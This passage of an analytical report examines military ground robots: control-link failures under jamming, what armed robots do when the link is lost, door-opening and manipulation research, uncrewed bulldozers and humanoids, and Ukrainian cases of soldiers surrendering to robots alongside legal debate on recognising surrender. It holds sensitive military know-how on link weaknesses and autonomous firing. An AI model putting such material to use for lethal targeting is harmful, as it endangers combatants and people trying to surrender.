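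Satellite links have the longest reach, but the antenna has to sit on top of the robot with a view of the sky. A damaged robot that soldiers recovered near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, had a wrecked wheel and had lost its Starlink terminal, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops post video of damaged ground robot being evacuated* (2026). The terminal also uses GPS to find its position, so heavy jamming can cut the connection, a soldier explained in CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline*. By July 2026, Russian forces were using jammers against Starlink itself, according to УНН's *росія намагається глушити Starlink, щоб протидіяти українським дронам* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters.

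SpaceX and the American government can also change the service. In early 2026, SpaceX first limited how fast terminals could move and still work, to stop Russian drone units from using them, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Russian ground robots lost their connection too. In March, a Ukrainian commander said soldiers were now walking beside many of these robots, which he took as a sign that the soldiers were steering them from close by, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink*.

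On 14 October, Ukraine's drones also began losing their Starlink link for 10 to 20 seconds at 110–120 km/h, one army corps told Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). Other units lost it at speeds as low as 72 km/h, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), which attributes the change to a White House request. The limits ended but were back by 12 November, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026). They mainly affect aircraft, because ground robots move much more slowly, but the supplier could also disrupt ground robots by lowering the limit to 5 km/h.

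Ukrainian crews therefore rarely rely on a single link. The unit in CEPA's account also uses Wi-Fi bridges, fibre and several mesh networks, depending on the terrain. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes crews keeping radio backups and airborne relays alongside Starlink.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

The best-documented case of an armed robot losing its control link is that of the Uran-9, a Russian tracked vehicle the size of a small tank with a 30 mm cannon. Russia tested it in Syria, and in April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Defence Ministry institute, told a conference in St Petersburg that the tests had gone badly. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) gives a full account in English.

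The designers intended the Uran-9 to work up to 3 km from its operator, but among low-rise buildings it managed only 300 to 500 m. An operator 300 m away in a town is well within reach of the people the robot is fighting. Operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half.

The trial would have failed even with a perfect control link. The sights could identify targets at no more than 2 km, and the cannon had six firing delays and one complete failure, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*. One optical station often gave false signals. Neither the weapons nor the sights were stabilised, so the vehicle had to stop to shoot. The rollers and suspension springs were also unreliable.

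These findings are more believable than most claims about combat robots because they came from the ministry that was buying the machine. They are hard to turn into a failure rate because Bendett doesn't give the number of missions or hours. He also doesn't record what the Uran-9 did during the long losses of control, an important omission for a vehicle with a loaded cannon. Anisimov expected that such machines would be unable to fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years, but Russia still accepted the Uran-9 into service in 2019. His forecast was too pessimistic for small armed robots, given their use in Ukraine, but has held up so far for vehicles as big as the Uran-9.

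### The evacuation near Pokrovsk

In an evacuation that Ukraine's 25th Airborne Brigade made public in March 2026, a robot called Bizon was carrying a soldier who had lost a foot to a mine. The route was 12 km each way. About halfway back, the crew was told to hide because there were so many drones overhead. Nets along the road made it hard to turn into the trees, so they stopped where they were, and an FPV drone hit the robot. The brigade commander said there was no communication for ten or fifteen minutes (Levytska, 2026, *Ground robotic system carrying wounded soldier survives FPV strike, fighter successfully evacuated*). He assumed the man was probably dead and wanted to send a drone to look. Some minutes later the soldier called. He had no new wounds, and troops from a neighbouring brigade took him the rest of the way. The operation took about 12 hours.

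ArmyInform's *Paratroopers rescued a severely wounded comrade near Pokrovsk* (2026) differs in reporting that the robot was moving when the drone hit, and that the lost contact was with the passenger, over an intercom in the capsule. It is therefore unclear whether the control link failed separately or the blast disabled everything. The commander could not tell whether the radio had broken or the passenger had died. The soldier survived because he could climb out and reach other people, which an unconscious man could not have done. In a case reported about two weeks earlier, also near Pokrovsk, another robot took a direct hit and still brought back two wounded men, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground drone takes direct FPV hit* (2026).

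### What the robot does without a link

Designers have to decide in advance what a robot does when commands stop arriving. The trigger must be on the robot, and is usually a timer that restarts with each message and runs out if none arrives. Khalil and Kwon's program brakes when its video goes stale, but it runs at the operator's end, so the order to brake still has to cross the link. Too short a timer halts the robot at every brief interruption, but a two-second timer lets a robot moving at 20 km/h travel 11 m without operator control.

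When the link fails, stopping is the simplest response and usually the safest for anyone nearby, but a robot that stops at the front may soon be lost. A casualty on board would be stranded and exposed to drone strikes (Small Wars Journal, 2025). A stopped robot can also block the only road, and if it is armed, an enemy who reaches it can take its gun.

The robot can instead go back along its track to the last place where it had a signal. In a building, that may mean going only a few metres back around a corner. Over longer distances, the robot has to navigate by itself, often without GPS, because jamming that cuts the link may also block GPS. Someone may have mined or blocked the route in the meantime. A robot that always retreats towards its operator could also show an enemy where the operator is.

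Continuing the mission after the link fails makes most sense for cargo robots, where the worst likely outcome is a lost load. TENCORE claims its AI KIT can do this at least in part. The risk is that nobody can call the robot back, which is serious for a demolition robot because who is near the target may have changed since the operator's last picture.

The gun needs its own rule for when the link fails, because an armed robot could keep driving with its weapon locked or stand still with it live. Locking the weapon protects bystanders from a robot nobody is watching, but it also lets an enemy disarm the robot with a jammer. If the robot remains free to fire, it may shoot someone no person has looked at.

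The 2012 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 prohibits semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and engaging new targets by themselves when communications fail or degrade. The rule does not cover targets that an operator selected before the link failed. That exception may be reasonable for a tank, but a man selected as a target can drop his rifle just as the link fails, and this rule would not stop the robot from firing at him.

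### Whether jamming makes autonomy inevitable

In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the remedy for jamming is a robot that does not need a control link. They call the "tether" to a human operator the one critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, because most become useless once electronic warfare, terrain or distance breaks it. They want systems that, given a goal, can plan a route, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it, but they say nobody has yet fielded one that does all of this.

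The argument is persuasive about driving, but it does not show that the robot must also decide when to fire. Steering by video needs a fast, steady connection for hours, while a robot that steers itself can cross a dead zone and report from the other side. If a 10-megabit-per-second video link fell to a hundredth of its capacity, a 100-kilobyte still picture would still reach the operator in about eight seconds, and the operator's yes or no is far smaller. Autonomous driving could therefore reduce the pressure to automate firing, because it leaves the remaining capacity for the one decision a person still makes. The vehicles in the Fort Knox demonstration already worked this way.

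The word "inevitable" also overstates how much of the problem comes from the link. The officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five, and blamed drones and rough terrain. Better software would help with the terrain but would not stop a drone. According to RAND, putting enough computing power on the robot makes it much more expensive and complex, while computing elsewhere makes it depend on the link again. For machines that may last three or four missions, a second radio could be a better use of money than more onboard computing.

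Eight seconds is acceptable when the target is a bunker or a gun position that has been there all day. It is far too long for a robot in a corridor with someone coming through the next door, and in a total blackout the operator cannot respond at all. Under jamming, an army has to let its robots fire without human approval, accept losing them in such encounters, or send them only where they can wait. Driving software makes the first option easier, since a robot that can recognise people well enough to avoid them has part of what it needs to aim at them. American policy leaves that option open. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, although Pentagon officials often speak as if it did.

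## Robot arms for doors, obstacles and explosives

A robot arm has to apply enough force to move objects without breaking anything or tipping the robot over, whereas driving software mostly has to keep the robot from touching things. Video shows an operator where the gripper is, but not how hard it is pulling. A stiff door handle is therefore difficult for both software and a remote operator.

### Opening an unfamiliar door

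In *DoorBot*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) built a wheeled robot with two arms and tested it on doors that were new to it in eight university buildings. The robot first measures the distance to many points on the door with a depth camera. Software fits a flat plane to these points to find where the door is and which way it faces, and the robot drives up to it. Image-recognition software then finds the handle and marks its outline. A small neural network, trained on 1,303 photographs of handles, predicts where to grip the handle and which way it turns. Software then calculates the joint angles needed to bring the gripper to that point, and the arm moves there.

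From then on, the robot relies largely on the electric current in the arm's motors, which rises when a joint meets resistance. If the gripper closes on almost nothing, it has missed the handle, and the robot backs off and tries again. If the handle resists strongly, the arm may be turning it the wrong way, so the robot tries the other direction. If the door is locked, the handle resists in both directions. Once the handle has turned, the robot pulls back slightly, and the change in current shows whether to push or pull the door.

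On five of the doors, the robot succeeded in all 25 attempts with this feedback, but in only 40% when it fixed every step in advance and had to guess the directions. The researchers also used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to predict from the camera picture whether to push or pull, and it was right 65% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a picture of a closed door can't show whether objects are piled up behind it.

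The robot succeeded in 90% of attempts across all 20 doors, or about 87% excluding cabinets, which it opened every time. It failed every attempt at a door with a C-shaped bar, and its depth camera worked poorly on doors with large glass areas. An attempt counted as a success once the door was open more than 45 degrees, so these figures don't cover going through the doorway.

Walking through a doorway can be harder for a robot than opening the door. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, Penco and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid called Alex opened the same laboratory door 23 times in one night without a failure. The researchers did not repeat the walk through the doorway, because Alex walked so unreliably that a fall might have damaged it. Alex did get through in single runs, one of which took 45 seconds. In another, a person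 pulled the door out of its hand four times and then blocked the doorway. Alex tried again each time, waited for the person to move and finished in 65 seconds.

Each new door also took an expert's time. Programming Alex's first complete passage through a door took about 11 hours, and a second door took about two. Adapting the software to a break-room door took nearly two hours more, partly because the handle had a stronger spring. One of the project's funding agreements is labelled "Breaching", so a military use is clearly intended. Two hours is quick for a laboratory but too long for a squad to wait outside an apartment.

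### Reach, strength and balance

The torque that a held object puts on an arm's shoulder joint is the object's weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from the joint. Holding 10 kg at 0.5 m takes 49 newton-metres, and holding it at 1.5 m takes 147. An arm can therefore lift much more weight near its body than at full stretch. A longer arm also has more of its own weight to hold up, so it needs stronger motors, which add more weight.

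The robot may tip over before the motors reach their limit. Suppose a 70 kg tracked robot has its centre of mass 30 cm behind the front of its tracks and holds a load 1.5 m in front of them. It starts to tip when the load reaches 14 kg (70 × 0.3 = 14 × 1.5), or with a lighter load if the arm is heavy. A heavier robot can hold more but is harder to carry and to get up stairs. Lifting the same load twice as fast takes twice the power.

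Published figures for bomb-disposal robots show that larger robots can generally reach farther and lift more. Teledyne FLIR's medium-sized Centaur weighs about 73 kg and has an arm that reaches over 1.8 m. The company's Kobra reaches about 3.4 m and lifts up to 150 kg with the arm close in, but it belongs to a US Army class that allows robots of up to 318 kg. Boston Dynamics' arm for Spot reaches about 1 m. It can lift 11 kg briefly, but only 5 kg continuously at half a metre, and the arm itself weighs 8 kg, more than half of Spot's load limit.

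An army has less reason to automate these arms than to automate driving. A bomb usually stays where it is, so the operator can work slowly, and a clumsy grip may set it off. According to CTech, soldiers use a touchscreen or joystick to steer small Israeli robots that search for explosives. Research systems have also tended to divide the work between the operator and the robot. Calvert and colleagues describe an earlier project in which a PackBot went through doors by itself after an operator specified the type of door. In another, NASA's Valkyrie humanoid handled explosive devices while an operator loaded and edited its routines.

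### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

The best-known public test of robots doing this kind of work took place in California in June 2015. DARPA set it up after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where people needed help in places too radioactive to enter. DVIDS's *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015) records that 23 teams competed, and that each had an hour to complete eight tasks over a badly degraded link between robot and operator. Each robot had to drive a car, get out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross rubble and climb stairs. The remaining task was a surprise, such as moving a plug from one socket to another.

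KAIST's robot, DRC-Hubo, won by finishing all eight tasks in 44 minutes and 28 seconds, according to IEEE Spectrum. It could kneel and roll on wheels at its knees, so it had to walk much less. Only three teams completed every task, according to The Robot Report.

Even successful arm work was slow. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) reports that Momaro, a German robot with wheeled legs, opened the door in 2 minutes 25 seconds on the first day, after missing the handle because it stood too far away, and in 27 seconds on the second. One operator placed the robot in front of the door and another steered its hand under the handle. Cutting the wall took over 12 minutes, and the plug task took almost 10.

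NPR (2015) counted "dozens of falls" over the two days. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues) reports that most humanoids fell and that no two-legged robot that fell got up again. CHIMP, an American robot with tracks on its limbs, got up by itself, while crews lifted other fallen robots with a gantry. Arms caused some of the balance problems. Atkeson's robot nearly pushed itself over while drilling, but its software detected the problem and froze the robot until an operator could recover it.

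Atkeson and colleagues found that no robot was fully remote-controlled or fully autonomous. An operator usually pointed out the object, and software then planned the movement. Most teams prepared for little variation because they knew what kind of handle and valve to expect. KAIST, the winning team, had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Operators on all six top teams made major errors, and the researchers came to see operators as the source of both the good performance and many of the failures. A lost communications link also led CHIMP to crash the car.

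### Learned control since 2025

Engineers wrote most of those routines by hand. Many newer robots use a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and joint measurements into movements. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained one called DoorMan entirely in simulation, varying the doors' sizes, springs, surfaces and lighting. On real doors it had not been trained on, DoorMan got a Unitree humanoid through 83% of the time. Expert operators controlling the same robot with a virtual-reality headset succeeded 80% of the time, and people with less than a day's practice succeeded 60% of the time. DoorMan was also 23 to 32% faster. The operators often misjudged the springs in the handle and hinge, which they could not feel through the headset.

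That is a reason to automate arms even without jamming. It is weaker than the percentages suggest. Calvert and colleagues point out that the DoorMan paper does not give the number of attempts, so the gap between 83% and 80% may be due to chance. They also note that DoorMan processed its images on a computer off the robot. That version would stop working if the connection failed.

A four-legged ANYmal with an arm did better in earlier research, getting through one spring-loaded door in 38 of 40 attempts. In both failures, according to a June 2026 work with the same title as Calvert's paper, the robot opened the door but caught on a protruding part of the doorway that the simulation had left out. The robot relied on external cameras or printed markers to locate the handle, and an enemy's house would have neither.

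Several projects report separate results for familiar and unfamiliar conditions. *DAM-VLA* (2026) tested picking up and placing objects, and *ObjDream* (2026) tested four tabletop jobs, including pressing a button and sweeping. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested longer sequences, some with only new kinds of objects. *Video2DoorTraversal* (2026) tested a robot with wheeled legs going through push doors.

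| Project | Work | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAM-VLA* | picking up and placing | 91% | 82% |
| *ObjDream* | four tabletop jobs | 74% | 55% |
| *Beyond Data Scaling* | multi-step tabletop jobs (weighted score) | 87% | 83% |
| *Video2DoorTraversal* | push doors | 97% | 81% |

The unfamiliar conditions were still fairly mild, involving new objects, backgrounds or clutter in a laboratory, or doors similar in structure to those used in training. *Video2DoorTraversal* also builds its simulation from a video of a door, so, like Lava's scan of the supply route, it works only if someone or something has been there first.

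The figures are far lower in a broader test. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten learned policies on 100 demonstrations of each of 18 real tasks, then ran them on two-armed robots. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of 180 attempts. It stacked bowls 60% of the time, but none of the ten policies ever inserted a charger. Expert operators completed every task with the same arms, so the hardware did not cause the policies' failures. The operators are a demanding comparison, because each had over 1,500 hours of practice and they had helped to collect the training data.

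The same π0.5 policy had succeeded about 66% of the time in familiar conditions in the *ObjDream* trials. The robots and training differed, but the contrast suggests that success depends at least as much on the task as on the policy. *RoboDojo*'s published count also ends on 3 July 2026, and its verified ranking accepts only models that their developers release, so private models may do better.

In *RoboDojo*, many policies failed to correct mistakes. In a simulated task with a key, they often went on to the insertion movement after failing to line the key up. New backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects cut the score of the leading policy in simulation from 22 to under 2 out of 100. Some systems can recover from a bad start. In *OpenHEART* (2026), a legged robot gripped a drawer handle badly, let go, gripped it again within a second and opened the drawer. A person in the gripper's way,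 unlike a drawer, may move or get hurt while the robot tries again.

### Bulldozers and breaching vehicles

Pushing an obstacle aside takes much less precision than turning a door handle. A bulldozer's blade does not have to grip anything, and an error of a few centimetres seldom matters. This is one reason robots have cleared obstacles in combat, while robotic door opening is mostly still in the laboratory.

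The Israeli military's Panda is a 50-ton Caterpillar D9 bulldozer that Elta Systems, part of Israel Aerospace Industries, converted to work without a crew. It digs, opens paths and removes obstacles. Crewed D9s carry an operator and a commander, and anti-tank missiles hit several as they led troops forward. According to Israel Hayom (2024), the military greatly expanded its use of Pandas in response. In *IAI says Israeli military is using its teaming system*, Lappin reports that the manufacturer confirmed its uncrewed vehicles had served in recent operations. A company video showed bulldozers alongside M113 troop carriers, a type that Israel has loaded with explosives and sent into Gaza.

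Reports differ on how much the Panda does alone. When the bulldozer first went into action, Ynetnews called it autonomous and wrote that it did long engineering jobs "without human involvement". The IDF's own *Innovation on the Modern Battlefield* (2023) describes specially trained personnel controlling it from afar. Another Ynetnews report describes the controls as a rugged tablet and a game controller, with live video and a display of the route and obstacles. The Panda may do some of its own driving, but the more detailed descriptions show a person directing the clearing work.

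The operator can be very far away. At a military exhibition in Alabama in 2025, an operator controlled one of these bulldozers at a test site in central Israel, according to Al-Monitor (2025). Light in a fibre cable takes about a tenth of a second to travel between the two places and back, and a real connection takes longer. During a half-second delay, a bulldozer moving at 5 km/h travels about 70 cm. An operator can allow for that on open ground, but less easily beside a house or on rubble that may have people inside or beneath it.

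American trials have relied on remote control too. In April 2018, at Grafenwöhr in Germany, American and British engineers practised breaking through a defended obstacle with remote-controlled vehicles, including a British Terrier digger. In 2025 the heavy RACER vehicle, which has self-driving software, carried a mine-clearing line charge, but driving is a separate problem from deciding where to breach or whether a lane is safe for troops.

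### Military humanoids

The case for a humanoid soldier is that cities are built for people, so a machine with legs and hands could, in principle, climb stairs, turn door handles and use the tools it finds inside. So far, humanoids have shown these skills mainly in laboratories.

Foundation, a San Francisco start-up, sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine in February 2026. eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* (2026) says they were sent for reconnaissance, while Vasylchuk's *Ukraine is already testing humanoid robots on the front line* describes logistics work in hazardous areas. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* lists as drawbacks the price of about $150,000, the need for regular recharging and humanoids' tendency to lose their balance. The Phantom also depends on about 20 motors. If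 each had a 99% chance of lasting through a mission, all 20 would last in only 82% of missions. Foundation still plans to build thousands a year.

In July 2026 Ukraine announced a grant competition for humanoids of its own. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, said the aim was to use robots as much as possible at the front and reduce the risk to soldiers, according to Gwara Media. Later that month, Brave1 planned to split just over $2.4 million in further grants between humanoids, laser air defence, radars and other projects, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new grant list reads like map of war* (2026). The total would buy 16 Phantoms. The competition shows what the government wants, but the designs have yet to be proven.

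Ukraine's purchases are better evidence of what its army finds useful. The Defence Ministry approved 67 new models of ground robot in the first half of 2026, none of them two-legged, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots*. By mid-year, one government marketplace had supplied 1,028 ground robots for $11.7 million, or about $11,400 each. For the price of one Phantom, a brigade could buy 13 of these robots to carry ammunition and bring back the wounded. A humanoid would have to justify its higher price indoors, where wheels and tracks struggle. Alex could open a door every time, but its developers did not yet trust it to keep walking through.

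## Capturing people through restraint and surrender

Capturing a person involves four tasks: recognising that they are surrendering, holding them under threat of force until soldiers arrive, physically restraining them if they resist, and caring for them afterwards. In Ukraine, remotely driven robots have held people under threat, and at least one has carried a prisoner away from the front. Operators and soldiers recognised the surrenders, and none of the accounts below describes a robot gripping or tying up a prisoner.

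### What the law requires

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on anyone hors de combat, or out of the fight. This covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but the ban on attacking people who have surrendered is also customary law, which binds every state.

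The article protects anyone whom the attacker recognises "or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as hors de combat, so an army could not easily excuse a shooting by blaming its robot's poor camera. A wounded man who can no longer fight is protected even if he gives no signal. Other rules, summarised in *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British campaign group Article 36, require attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and forbid them to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors.

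DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* divides surrender into an attempt, a processing stage and completion. Robots complicate the processing stage most, because the soldiers have signalled their surrender but nobody is there to take them into custody.

The Third Geneva Convention of 1949 protects soldiers once they are in enemy hands. The captor must treat prisoners humanely, give them food, water and medical care, and move them out of danger as soon as possible. It must also protect them from "public curiosity", and publishing the videos that supply most of the evidence about surrenders to robots may conflict with that duty. If unusual combat conditions prevent evacuation, Article 41 of Additional Protocol I requires the captor to release the prisoners and take all feasible precautions for their safety. A robot crew with no infantry nearby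 could easily be unable to evacuate prisoners.

### The Kharkiv assault of July 2025

On 9 July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in Kharkiv Oblast had surrendered to its ground robots. The brigade did not say when the surrender took place, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian assault brigade captures Russian troops using only drones and robots* (2025). Nearly everything known about the assault comes from the brigade's statement, its video and later interviews with its soldiers.

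Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* gives the fullest account of the surrender. An FPV drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines, which held 21 to 22.5 kg of TNT in total, struck the entrance to a dugout. Part of the dugout was still standing, so the operators were ordered to hit it again. As a second robot approached, two surviving Russians held up a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. The Ukrainians spotted the sign from an aerial drone, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*. An operator then flew a small Mavic reconnaissance drone down to the two men and used its movements to beckon them. They followed it towards the Ukrainian lines.

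The brigade described the operation as "without infantry and without casualties", according to *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025). Infantry did not fight, but it was part of the plan. The unit's commander, Zinkevych, says in *Inside Ukraine’s robot war revolution* that assault groups waited 5 km from the target and took over the position within 15 minutes of the surrender. Two earlier assaults by neighbouring units had failed. Soldiers also completed the capture. "Our comrades put them face down on the ground and took them," an operator known as Major recalled in *Why Ukraine Remains the World’s Most Innovative War Machine*.

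A month later, the Philadelphia Inquirer's *A drone lab on the front lines* (2025) gave a very different version, in which the robot launched a rocket and broadcast "Surrender or die", and seventeen Russians came out. The article may describe another operation, but it refers to the same brigade, region and month, and also calls the capture the first of its kind. The version with two prisoners is better supported because it matches the brigade's video and the operators' accounts.

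The 2025 assault has also resurfaced as though it were new. In April 2026, President Zelensky spoke of a position taken by robots, and 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots* found it unclear which mission had included the surrender. *Inside Ukraine's robot war revolution* identifies that mission as the 2025 assault.

The brigade's claim to be first applies only to ground robots. Nine Russians had already surrendered to an aerial drone with a loudspeaker in February 2025, after an operation lasting several days, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Nine Russians surrender to drone with loudspeaker operated by Ukrainian paratroopers* (2025).

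### Later surrenders

In January 2026, three Russian soldiers near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, surrendered to a Droid TW-7.62, a small ground robot with a machine gun, according to its manufacturer, DevDroid. SOFX's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault* (2026) reports that the men walked up to the gun one by one and that one appeared to be covered in blood. Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* describes a remotely operated machine, although its title suggests that software made the capture. DevDroid says the robot can detect and track targets automatically, which is different from recognising that a target has surrendered.

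A case from the same winter is more relevant to cities because it happened among houses and cellars. A platoon commander in the 131st Reconnaissance Battalion, known as Viter, described it to 24 Канал in September. Scouts were searching a settlement for Russians whose exact position they did not know, and sent robots and FPV drones ahead where they could. One group still came under fire, lost a man and pulled back. For five to seven minutes, bomber drones, FPV drones and a robot with a heavy machine gun attacked the Russians. Four or five of them then shouted that they wanted to surrender, and scouts nearby were able to talk to them.

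Six months earlier, another member of the battalion described what may be the same operation in Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026). He said that the Russians near Huliaipole heard a machine gun and gave up, and that soldiers behind the robot took them prisoner. If his account is right, the robot was useful because it brought a heavy gun forward without exposing a crew, and the Russians might have surrendered just as readily to a crewed gun.

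The largest claim concerns Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive in the Donbas in September 2026. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports Kyiv's claim that robots dropped behind Russian lines and troop carriers packed with explosives led to the capture of more than 250 soldiers. It is doubtful how much the robots contributed. Petro Horbatenko, chief of staff of the corps that carried out the operation, said the Russians surrendered because they had no food or water and, most importantly, "were completely surrounded" (NV, *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water*, 2026). Some prisoners said in a Ukrainian military video that they had eaten bark and grass, but nobody has independently verified the footage (Walsroder Zeitung, *„Trojanische“ Panzer und Kampfroboter zwingen russische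 Soldaten zur Kapitulation*, 2026).

Soldiers surrender to aerial drones much more often. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian drone units forced over 100 Russian soldiers to surrender this winter* describes operators keeping people in view and directing them until ground troops could take them into custody. Russian forces use the method too. In June 2026 the state news agency RIA Novosti reported that a Russian drone had guided a Ukrainian soldier to Russian positions to surrender.

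### Whether a machine can recognise surrender

In *Twenty seconds to comply* (2015), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, examines what would happen without an operator watching. He assumes for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon can already tell military targets from civilian ones. Its software might, for example, classify as an enemy soldier every human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A man who has just laid his rifle at his feet would still meet that test, so the weapon would also have to recognise that he was surrendering.

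Sparrow also argues that the signals for surrender depend on context. They differ between countries and kinds of unit, so the machine has to recognise the intention behind them. Fighters may also fake surrender in order to attack. This is perfidy, a violation of the law of war, because it makes soldiers unwilling to accept genuine surrenders. Enemies could easily fool a machine that stopped whenever someone raised their hands, but a machine that rejected too many signals would kill people who had given up.

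A robot's inability to take prisoners makes this worse. If soldiers surrender to a robot and nobody comes to collect them, Sparrow thinks they may rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. The robot's side might then treat every surrender to a robot as a trick.

Sparrow's argument is partly out of date. He wrote that the best computer vision of 2015 could not reliably recognise objects from a moving machine in natural light. Current image models can read a handwritten sign or describe a man with his hands up, at least when the picture is clear. His argument about context has lasted better. The Russians near Kharkiv held up cardboard, those in the settlement shouted, and those near Lyman walked towards the gun. An operator who had followed the fighting could understand each of these actions, but a robot without a microphone would have missed the shouting, and an attacker might also walk towards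 a gun.

How reliable the machine must be is a moral question as well as a technical one. Sparrow sets out three possible standards but does not choose between them. The lowest is the actual performance of human soldiers, who sometimes fail to notice a surrender or don't bother to look. The next is the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort. The highest is near perfection, on the grounds that people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked at all and that there is no obvious upper limit to how reliable machines can be.

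The Ukrainian cases cannot show whether any robot meets even the lowest standard, because people made the decisions. They also cannot provide an error rate for remote operators, because the number of failed attempts is unknown. Brigades and manufacturers chose which videos to publish, and those videos are unlikely to include a man being killed while trying to surrender.

Sparrow considers several ways around the problem:

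- **Human approval of each attack.** This works only while the control link works and there is time to use it. It also means that the weapon is no longer autonomous.
- **Electronic surrender beacons.** Aircraft and tanks could carry them, but many infantry soldiers and most insurgents would not. A soldier who lost the beacon could not surrender to the machine.
- **Use only where surrender is easy to recognise.** A tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out. Sparrow prefers this approach, but considers infantry or irregular fighters in a city among the hardest cases.

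The Ukrainian crews effectively used human approval. This worked near Kharkiv because the link held and the second robot could wait while an operator read the sign.

Sparrow is less worried about weapons on a "tight leash", which strike soon after launch at targets a person is already watching. If a ship surrenders while a torpedo is on its way and is hit anyway, he calls this a tragedy but not a war crime. A weapon on a "long leash" searches for targets over a long period, and nobody has checked whether the person it attacks has surrendered. He is undecided about such weapons, but suggests that using them could come close to ordering that no quarter be given.

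One reported test fits the long-leash description, although it used quadcopters rather than ground robots. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's account that, about two years earlier, it sent ten autonomous quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They killed two Russian soldiers. Under those instructions, raising a hand to surrender would not have stopped an attack.

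### Whether a robot can hold fire longer

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reached a more hopeful conclusion in papers published in 2010 and 2013. A soldier who waits to be certain may be killed, so soldiers in danger tend to shoot when in doubt. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait, move closer for a better look or even let the other person shoot first. It also feels no fear or anger. Arkin therefore thought that robots might eventually follow the law of war better than people do, and that using them would then save lives.

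Oleg Fedorishin, DevDroid's head of research and development, makes much the same argument from experience. He says in Charter 97 (2026) that soldiers who appear to surrender have sometimes opened fire or set off a grenade at the last moment, and that if a robot approaches them, the worst outcome is losing "a piece of metal". Sending a robot also weakens one of Sparrow's worries, because a false surrender does much less harm when there is nobody for the attacker to kill.

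The Kharkiv case supports Arkin on this point. The crew had orders to strike again, but nobody on the Ukrainian side was within reach of the two Russians, so waiting put no Ukrainian life at risk. That advantage came from distance, not autonomy. A remotely driven robot provides it just as well, and its operator can also recognise the surrender. Arkin's argument is therefore a stronger case for sending a robot in place of a soldier than for letting the robot decide whether to strike without an operator.

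The advantage also shrinks when soldiers are close behind the robot, because it may have to protect them. In the settlement, the scouts had just lost a man and were still near enough to talk to the Russians. If the robot had held fire for too long, the next shot might have hit one of the scouts. Troops in urban fighting are often this close to their robots, partly because walls shorten the radio's range.

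An expendable robot holds fire only if its commander orders the crew to wait or its designers program the software to do so, and they may prefer not to lose the robot and its gun. The quadcopters near Bakhmut also had no lives of their own to protect. Arkin's argument shows that a robot has less to lose by holding fire, but not that an army will choose restraint.

### Physical restraint and less-lethal weapons

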